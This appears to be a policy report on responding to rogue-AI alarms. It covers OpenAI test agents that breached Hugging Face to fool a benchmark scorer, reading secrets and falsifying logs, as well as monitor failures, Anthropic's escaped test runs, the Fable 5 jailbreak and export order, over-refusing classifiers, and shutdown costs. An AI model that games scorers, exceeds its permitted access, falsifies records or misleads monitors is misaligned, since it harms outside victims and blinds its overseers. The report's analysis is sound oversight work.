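OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause a run unless they can conclusively clear an alert within 30 minutes. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary. An alert can take up to 30 minutes to reach staff, so the pause should come within an hour of detection, though detection may come late.

This reverses the burden of proof. In June the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. Now a run with a severe alert stops unless somebody can make the case for continuing. The change matters most when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. Suppose they call something conclusive when they are 95 per cent certain, a figure OpenAI does not give. If they had to prove the danger, they would let a run continue even when they thought the alert was 90 per cent likely to be real. Because they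 must instead prove that the alert is false, they have to pause the run even at a likelihood of 10 per cent.

The rule could have made a difference on 19 July. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. A pause at 13:03 would have come 100 minutes before agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. However, staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 13:03 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, which would let staff stop them all while working out which run was responsible.

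The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the staff had an explanation for the alert and apparently trusted it. OpenAI does not define "false positive". If the term includes alerts with an innocent explanation, the staff could have cleared this one within the half-hour, but if it covers only alerts about things that did not happen, they would have had to pause. The company is also drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. That list would probably have helped more in June, because the responders had seen the coordination and only needed to be told that it was serious.

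OpenAI also plans to stop evaluations automatically when the people it pages do not respond within a short time. This protects against unanswered pages, but in June someone did answer. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. That would prevent staff from dismissing a real alarm, but it would also remove the only people who could catch a false one before the run stopped.

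OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but the June alert had already come two weeks before the breach. For its investigation, OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and it does not say whether the deployed version had the same improvements. Catching this incident also does not show that a monitor avoids false alarms, since one that flagged every run would have caught it too.

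OpenAI has not said in these documents how often the new monitors page staff, or how many of the resulting pauses were unnecessary. A high rate of false pauses would waste research time and could lead staff to clear alerts quickly, which is the danger Brown saw at NORAD in 1980. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use, and promises more detail later.

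The monitors depend on accurate records, and the agents had been working on ways to falsify theirs. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, and all of these entries appeared to be small trials. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI had supplied the transcripts METR read.

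### Two weeks without training

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune reported that this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI says that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that does not cover the pause. The break-in was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI had meanwhile found signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.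 The full two weeks of the pause therefore cannot be attributed to the missed alarm, though at least some of that time probably can.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. They moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend, and its logs recorded more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but did not mention the possibility of a laboratory test. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

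An official reading that announcement could reasonably have suspected a hostile state or a rogue AI. The full details would have been even more alarming, because METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack. But METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check whether they had found their answers legitimately, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

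An alarm about a rogue AI that week would have been partly right. The attack was real, and no one at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. But the models were running on OpenAI's computers, and the company could stop them by ending a test. Hugging Face had already shut them out of its systems on 13 July. If a government had responded by cutting off networks across a region, the disconnection would have been a mistake even though the attack was real.

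The two companies discovered the connection partly by luck. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, neither made the link. Three days later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked, a detail that Willison (2026) singles out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If an official had telephoned the large AI laboratories on 16 July, the companies might have made the connection sooner, but only if the official had persuaded the laboratories to search their records. If asked simply whether its models were responsible, OpenAI would probably have sincerely said no.

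### Other laboratories' tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that the company stopped all such tests that day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. The next day it identified three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic therefore paused on suspicion, which OpenAI had not done in June, but Anthropic had just read about OpenAI's case and had much more reason to suspect a real breach.

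The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. The review missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and a closer review of these found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Fewer than one in a million flagged transcripts came from a serious break-in, so a trigger that relied on this crude signal alone would perform badly. The figure is not the false-alarm rate of a working monitor, though, because many of the flagged runs may have had permission to use the internet.

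More sophisticated monitors can miss real incidents. Anthropic tested a new set, which read the models' written reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one it found most worrying, in which a model uploaded malicious code to a public software library. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

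Meta disclosed a similar case in August. One of its models got into another company's service after Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for Meta, mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular also built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so these five cases are not independent evidence of how often laboratories lose control of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised.

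Including OpenAI's, seven incidents were disclosed in about two months, all from tests that the people running them could stop. An official who hears that AI agents are breaking into computers should therefore seriously consider that a laboratory test is the cause. But the seven cases can't show how likely that is, because AI companies can search their own transcripts for escaped tests, while nobody can search in the same way for models that criminals are running or that have copied themselves to somebody else's machines.

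## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models within hours, on evidence that people still dispute. Officials feared that hackers and foreign spies would misuse the models, and used export law to prevent it. Neither model was a rogue AI and nobody shut down a network, but the case is relevant here because the government stopped a working AI system very quickly and took far longer to let it run again.

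The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share an underlying system that is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of getting past such safeguards.

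Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 soon after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, but added that every leading model's hacking abilities were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. The times below for 12 June come mainly from a New York Times report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

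| Date and Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 June | Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1:15 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models unless Anthropic obtained a licence |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic had cut off every user |
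| 26 June | The department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at about 1 p.m. with the 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. The order came four hours after that call, which left time for a long argument, but on Anthropic's account it had no warning before the call.

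### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain what those users could do with them. Most of the government's case therefore comes from officials' remarks to reporters.

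The best argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own decision that the model without its safeguards was too dangerous for the public. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a risk that would justify government action with any other technology. Amazon had got past them in some way within two days of the release. An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic.

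Officials also doubted that Anthropic was taking the problem seriously. They had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with Mythos access had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that the company had cut off that customer without any such threat. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations denied this.

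### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic accepted that Amazon had found a way round one of its safeguards but denied that this gave anyone a dangerous new ability. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order and later described its contents in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

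Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others supported its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities.

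The disagreement is about whether a small jailbreak is a sign that a large one is possible. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. A jailbreak could get some of those requests through without unlocking dangerous abilities, and Anthropic believes Amazon's did only this. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and officials could reasonably think an early success made others more likely. The published evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers achieved, but is much less informative about what a determined foreign intelligence service could have done.

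### Who checked the evidence?

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). But people briefed on the discussions told the New York Times that the department's testing of Fable had revealed no significant concerns. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient, while sources told the New York Times that NSA officials had no part in the decision. Both accounts could be true if NSA staff read the findings and left the decision to others.

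The government has not published an assessment that would settle this. In an 18 June letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026), a bipartisan group of House members asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same capability. In a 3 August letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators were still asking what standards the administration used.

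Some critics suspect officials had another motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thinks the June order looks like retaliation, though a White House official called the Pentagon dispute completely unrelated. The public hostility does not establish why officials acted on 12 June.

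No official body has found that the order was a mistake. The government's decision to lift it doesn't amount to such a finding, because Anthropic had changed its safeguards by then. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, it weakens the case for the order, but CAISI's own report would be better evidence.

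### Why a ban on foreigners cut off Americans

The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Users' locations would not have been enough, because a foreign national might be working in California.

Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, lists internal tools, autonomous agents and sales platforms that might send requests on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic would have needed its business customers to sort their employees and contractors by nationality and block some of them in systems Anthropic did not run.

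The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Anthropic faced no comparable penalty for cutting off Americans, so the safest response was to cut off everyone. Italy's block on a shared Cloudflare address likewise affected many people it was not aimed at.

However, the short deadline may not fully explain the shutdown. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang Lutnick when he realised that the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The officials' first demand that day had also been to take both models down. Anthropic therefore shut down more than the order's wording required, but perhaps no more than officials wanted.

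That would also help answer Brown's question of why models too dangerous for Canadians should be safe for Americans. Export law may have been the fastest tool available. Kessler told Congress that a private letter of this kind does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. But export law was poorly suited to a service people use over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export.

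A narrower order was possible for Mythos 5, at least with more time. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. This was possible because Anthropic already knew which organisations had Mythos 5, but it could not have listed Fable 5's users in an afternoon.

### What customers lost

Security teams made the most serious complaint. Companies had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems and test their defences. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that the order cut this work short while defenders still had a chance to get ahead of attackers. More than 125 security specialists and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Fortune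 (2026). They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

The loss was probably smaller than the letter implies. Opus 4.8 remained available, and some Glasswing partners kept an older preview version of Mythos, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had been telling operators of industrial systems that they did not need Mythos. Fable 5 refused much security work anyway, so the teams with Mythos 5 lost the most. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired during those weeks, or shown that an attack succeeded because a defender lacked the model.

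Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US over losing access to Fable 5. It claimed the loss had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). "Existential" is hard to accept without more evidence because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, though sudden withdrawal can disrupt a small company.

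No one has published a measurement of the financial loss. While the outcome was still unclear, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the order reduced the chance of Anthropic pricing its stock market listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88 per cent to about 78 per cent. The senators noted that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the order, and worried that customers would turn to Chinese models. They offered no evidence that the order caused the rise.

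### Hours to stop, 18 days to restart

A few officials and a company that controlled its own service were enough to stop the models, but restarting them required several agencies to agree that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Nobody had defined a sufficient fix beforehand. Early on, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which Herrera and Nolan found many security experts consider impossible with any current model. Anthropic's engineers reached Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled.

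According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the issue and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA told it the changes were not good enough. Anthropic made further changes, and agency heads gradually approved them. Officials had imposed the order without a formal review across departments, but lifting it involved at least half a dozen government bodies.

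The main fix was a new classifier that recognises the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the same flaws and that a filter tuned to one technique does not stop undiscovered ones. The fix therefore addressed the evidence that had prompted the order, but not the larger fear that someone would find a better jailbreak.

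The episode also had a lasting drawback, since the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. Excessive caution can also hurt defenders. The senators mentioned that during OpenAI's accidental attack in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models' refusals hindered the work.

In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use it found, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Even then, Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved American organisations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

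The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that such emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. That limit would not have shortened this shutdown, which lasted 18 days. Published criteria for lifting the order might have shortened it, because Anthropic's engineers would have known on the first day what they had to fix.

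## What a mistaken disconnection would cost

Anthropic's customers could switch to another model in June 2026, but there is no second internet to switch to. Governments have shut down the internet in their countries many times, usually during protests, elections or school exams, so economists have tried to estimate what a country loses when this happens. Their highest estimate is about 500 times their lowest. The estimates also leave out deaths and damage to computer security, which could matter as much as lost output.

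### Three ways to price a shutdown

*The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a Deloitte report for Facebook, estimates the cost of shutdowns using studies that link economic growth to the use of mobile data and broadband. It treats a one-day shutdown as the loss of one day of that benefit. The estimated daily loss per 10 million people is $23.6 million in highly connected countries, $6.6 million in countries with medium connectivity and $0.6 million in poorly connected ones. The growth studies measure effects that build up over years, so Deloitte warns that the figures may be too high for a very short shutdown. It expects long or repeated shutdowns to cost much more, because firms run out of work they can postpone and start to hold back investment.

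Journalists mostly quote NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, or COST, which an internet monitoring group offers online for "rough estimates". It builds partly on a formula from West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*:

loss = GDP × fraction of the year × digital share of the economy × (1 + multiplier)

West estimated that a week without the internet would cost the United States at least $54.1 billion. That is about 15 per cent of a week's output, although the internet sector made up only 6 per cent of the economy. The estimate uses a multiplier of 1.54 to account for business elsewhere that depends on the digital sector. The multiplier comes from a 2009 study of how many other jobs each internet job supports. It may suit a permanent closure, but a café near an online retailer's office doesn't lose its customers because the retailer's website is down for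 a day.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, instead looks for the effect of past shutdowns in economic data. Governments tend to cut the internet during unrest, and unrest itself harms the economy, so the two effects are hard to separate. The society's NetLoss calculator therefore works in two stages (Internet Society, 2025). The first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns. The second tests whether countries with longer predicted shutdowns had lower output. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns have no effect on the economy except through the shutdowns they help predict, which is doubtful, since an earlier shutdown might have driven investors away.

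In the Internet Society's worked example, ten days without the internet cost India $83 million, or 0.03 per cent of its output over those days. The figure is low partly because the last step multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type, 35 per cent in the example, which has no obvious connection with the damage. Without that step, the loss is still under 0.1 per cent of output.

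| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out | Loss as a share of output while offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | The growth that countries gain from internet use | Harm to safety, later loss of investment | 1.9 per cent, for a rich and well-connected country |
| West | The whole digital sector, plus knock-on losses | Lost taxes and confidence, and any work made up later | 15 per cent, for the United States |
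| Internet Society | The statistical link between shutdowns and yearly GDP | Harm to safety, and losses that firms recover within the year | 0.03 per cent, for India |

Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) used two methods to estimate the cost of a one-day internet shutdown in India in *Net Loss*, the paper behind an earlier version of the calculator. COST gave $1.43 billion, and their own method gave $67.9 million. They suspect that COST overestimates because it does not separate the effect of a shutdown from other things that depress output. But a table in their appendix puts India's loss at $8.0 billion a day, over a hundred times the $67.9 million in their main text. They probably treated the effect as 0.003 percentage points of GDP in the main text and as 0.003 of GDP in the appendix. They caution that their results are correlations, and the effect on GDP was no longer statistically significant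 when they allowed for Covid-19 cases.

The estimates differ partly because the methods count different things. If a customer buys a sofa on Thursday because the shop's website was down on Wednesday, West's formula counts a loss, but yearly GDP is unchanged. This could explain a large gap between the estimates, but it could hardly explain a factor of 500.

### Iran's shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

Iran has had three long shutdowns since mid-2025, and its officials and business groups have published daily costs that can be compared with the models. The Internet Society recorded almost 12 days of disruption in June 2025, including about three days of near-total shutdown. A second shutdown lasted about 20 days in January 2026. The third ran from 28 February to 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026).

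The table converts each estimate into a share of Iran's output, which is about $1.02 billion a day on the International Monetary Fund's figures.

| Estimate | Loss per day | Share of daily output |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss, with the effect size from its Indian example | Under $1 million | 0.1 per cent |
| Deputy communications minister, direct losses in the digital sector | $14 million | 1.4 per cent |
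| Deloitte's medium band, scaled to Iranian incomes | $15 million | 1.5 per cent |
| COST, for January 2026 | $37 million | 3.7 per cent |
| Communications minister, whole economy | $31 million to $50 million | 3 to 5 per cent |
| Chamber of Commerce, direct losses | $30 million to $40 million | 3 to 4 per cent |
| Deloitte's medium band, by population alone | $61 million | 6 per cent |
| Chamber of Commerce, with indirect losses | $70 million to $80 million | 7 to 8 per cent |

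The COST estimate comes from an analyst who used the tool for Fox News (2026), the deputy minister's from Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*, and the Chamber's from RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. The communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, gave only one figure for the whole economy, 50 trillion rials a day. *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts* (Baghishov, 2026) converted it to $50 million in January, and Iran International's *Iran internet shutdowns cost $31 million a day, official says* (2026) converted the same number of rials to $31 million in April. Iran has several exchange rates and the rial was falling, so the dollar figures are less precise than they look.

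Several estimates fall between $30 million and $40 million, but they may agree because they use similar methods. COST multiplies output by the size of the digital sector. The Iranian fact-checkers cited in ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) did the same, taking 4 per cent of daily GDP to get about $40 million. The ministry has not explained its calculation, but it may have reached its figure in much the same way. All these estimates would be wrong if some digital firms kept working or if the main damage was outside the digital sector.

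Hashemi's loss estimates vary greatly with how much of the economy they include. After the June 2025 shutdown he reported a loss of 150 trillion rials in a month, according to Iran International, or 5 trillion a day. In January 2026 he again put the digital economy's loss at 5 trillion rials a day, but he also gave a total that included the rest of the economy, which was ten times as large.

The rest of the economy clearly suffered. The head of an advertising company estimated that more than 90 per cent of online publishers had lost at least 70 per cent of their revenue. The owner of a clothing business with 50 to 60 employees told Bloomberg that 80 to 90 per cent of its marketing channels had closed, in a report ThePrint reprinted as *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026). The Chamber's Afshin Kolahi said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small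 internet-dependent businesses might lose their jobs. Hashemi has said that the jobs of about 10 million people depend on connectivity, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

Iran's government tried to reduce the damage by selling internet access to selected businesses. Mehdi Omidvar, a spokesman for the country's shopkeepers and tradespeople, objected that a seller with a connection gains nothing if the customers have none. For the same reason, a government that kept only "essential" firms online during an AI emergency would prevent less damage than it expected.

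NetBlocks put the total for the third shutdown at more than $2.6 billion after 70 days. Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran’s digital economy to brink* cites a news report that put it at $1.71 billion for the first two months. At the Chamber's highest daily figures, the whole shutdown would have cost $6 billion to $7 billion, nearly 2 per cent of a year's GDP. Nobody can check these totals against the national accounts, because the country was being bombed and its ports were blockaded at the same time.

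Iran is also an imperfect guide to a global cut. Its government kept state websites and essential services running on a domestic network. A cut that withdrew routes everywhere might leave no such network. Iran's digital sector is small, so a day offline would probably reduce output by a larger share in a richer country.

### When emergency calls fail

On 8 July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its mobile and internet services nationwide for about 26 hours, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Staff upgrading the network had removed a filter, and a flood of routing information then overwhelmed the core routers.

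Many Rogers customers could not reach 911, although other carriers' networks were working. A phone with no signal from its own carrier will normally use another carrier's network for an emergency call. But Rogers' towers were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call.

Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the outage for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that Rogers' engineers, like Facebook's in 2021, relied on the network itself to manage it. Staff also used Rogers phones, so they needed competitors' SIM cards to talk to each other. It took about 14 hours before they could read the error logs that revealed the cause. Rogers had earlier lowered the upgrade's risk rating from high to low because the first stages had gone well.

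A smaller failure in Australia had worse known consequences. On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the carrier Optus blocked emergency calls for about 14 hours, mainly in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Ordinary calls still worked, so phones stayed on the Optus network instead of switching to another carrier, and Optus did not notice the fault. Authorities linked at least two deaths to the 455 emergency calls that failed, though nobody can be sure an ambulance would have saved those people.

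Kerry Schott, who led the independent review for Optus's board, found that engineers had used the wrong procedure for the upgrade and had not diverted emergency calls first. Several customers told Optus's call centre that they could not reach the emergency number, but staff did not pass the warnings on. Officials who cut networks on purpose would need a way to receive such reports from people who may no longer be able to phone.

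A deliberate cut could cause the same problem for callers if officials disabled the core networks but left the towers on. Switching the towers off would help only if another carrier was still working, and in a nationwide cut there might not be one.

Two deaths are far too few for a reliable death rate, but a rough calculation shows why it matters that the economic models omit safety. Americans make about 240 million calls to 911 a year, or 660,000 a day. If every call failed for a day and one failed call in 10,000 led to a death, about 66 people would die. At the Optus ratio of 2 in 455, which is probably much too high for a typical 911 call, about 2,900 would. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so these deaths would be equivalent to a loss of between $0.9 billion and $38 billion, counting only failed emergency calls in one country.

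### CrowdStrike: a protective measure that failed

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. This lets it stop attacks that other programs would miss, but a fault in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers an update meant to help detect new attacks. The update referred to a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, so computers that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike had a program to check updates before release, but a fault in that program let this one through.

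The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers later found signs of disruption at more than 750 American hospitals.

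Recovery took far longer than 78 minutes because a crashed computer could not download the correction. Someone usually had to restart each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of the affected machines were working again after six days and about 99 per cent after ten.

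When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers, very few of the customers affected could have been facing a serious attack. They had installed the software to prevent this kind of damage. A mistaken disconnection would likewise cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, with no real threat to justify it. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so that a bad one crashes a few machines before it can reach millions. Officials could also disconnect networks in stages, but a real rogue AI might escape in the meantime.

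### What defenders lose

Cutting the network also weakens defences against whatever set off the alarm and against ordinary criminals. Most companies' security tools send their records to servers elsewhere, where analysts or AI systems look for signs of an attack. When the connection goes down, analysts stop receiving these records, software makers cannot deliver fixes, and responders at different companies lose the email and chat they use to compare findings. Defenders also lose the AI models they use through the cloud. An intruder already inside a company's own network could keep working there.

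An early example is the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released on 2 November 1988. It spread by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords, and it infected the same machines repeatedly until they were too busy running copies of it to do anything else. The usual estimate, partly a guess, is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

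Many sites disconnected to protect themselves while programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed the worm. Berkeley sent out repairs over the network within hours. Eichin and Rochlis, two of the MIT team, argued in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt themselves and others, because they received the repairs later and could not report what they had found. Some of these sites also relayed email for others, and disconnecting delayed it. One delayed message contained instructions for stopping the worm, which a friend of Morris had posted anonymously in the early hours of 3 November. It took more than a day to reach many of the people who needed it.

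The lesson depends on what the program does and whether a repair exists. The Morris worm overloaded computers but did not destroy data, so a site that stayed connected risked a day of disruption and got the repair sooner. If the worm had wiped disks, disconnecting early might have been the sensible choice. Programmers could analyze the Morris worm in a night, but they may have no quick repair for an AI that changes its methods.

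In 1988 the experts who were cut off could still telephone each other if they had the numbers. Many telephone systems now run over the internet, so a wide disconnection today could cut off phone service too.

### A range for a global cut

Nobody has ever cut the whole internet, so any estimate of the cost is mostly assumption. A simple one uses this formula, with times in days:

loss = world output per day × share lost × (length of the cut + restart time)

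The assumptions are as follows:

- **World output** is about $120 trillion a year, or $330 billion a day and $14 billion an hour.
- **The share lost** is output that the world never makes up. For a day it ranges from 2 per cent, close to Deloitte's figure for a well-connected country, to 15 per cent, from West's formula. For an hour the lower figure is 1 per cent, because people can postpone most of an hour's work. For a week the range is 5 to 30 per cent, because postponement stops working and shortages spread.
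- **Restart time** is counted in equivalent days of full outage, so two days at half service count as one.
- **Electricity stays on**, and so do private networks that do not use the internet.
- **Deaths and security damage** are left out, as is anything a rogue AI might do.

| | One hour | One day | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output during the cut | $14 billion | $330 billion | $2.3 trillion |
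| Share lost, low to high | 1 to 15 per cent | 2 to 15 per cent | 5 to 30 per cent |
| Restart time, low to high | None to 12 hours | 6 hours to 2 days | 1 day to 1 week |
| **Loss, low to high** | **$0.1 billion to $27 billion** | **$8 billion to $150 billion** | **$130 billion to $1.4 trillion** |
| Geometric middle | $2 billion | $35 billion | $430 billion |

The 30 per cent figure is a judgement, but a plausible one. In April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, Britain's output was about a quarter lower than in February, even though millions of people could still work from home over the internet.

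Two other figures provide a rough check on the estimate for a day. Digital Blackout Iran's *Internet blackout simulation update* (2026), an anonymous simulation, puts the loss from a one-day outage in every country at $25.4 billion. It does not publish its coefficients, so its agreement with the middle figure is only mildly reassuring. The CrowdStrike failure is more informative. It cost at least $5.4 billion while crashing under 1 per cent of Windows computers, which makes $8 billion for a day without any internet look too low. The comparison is imperfect because those computers stopped working altogether, while a disconnected computer can still run a spreadsheet.

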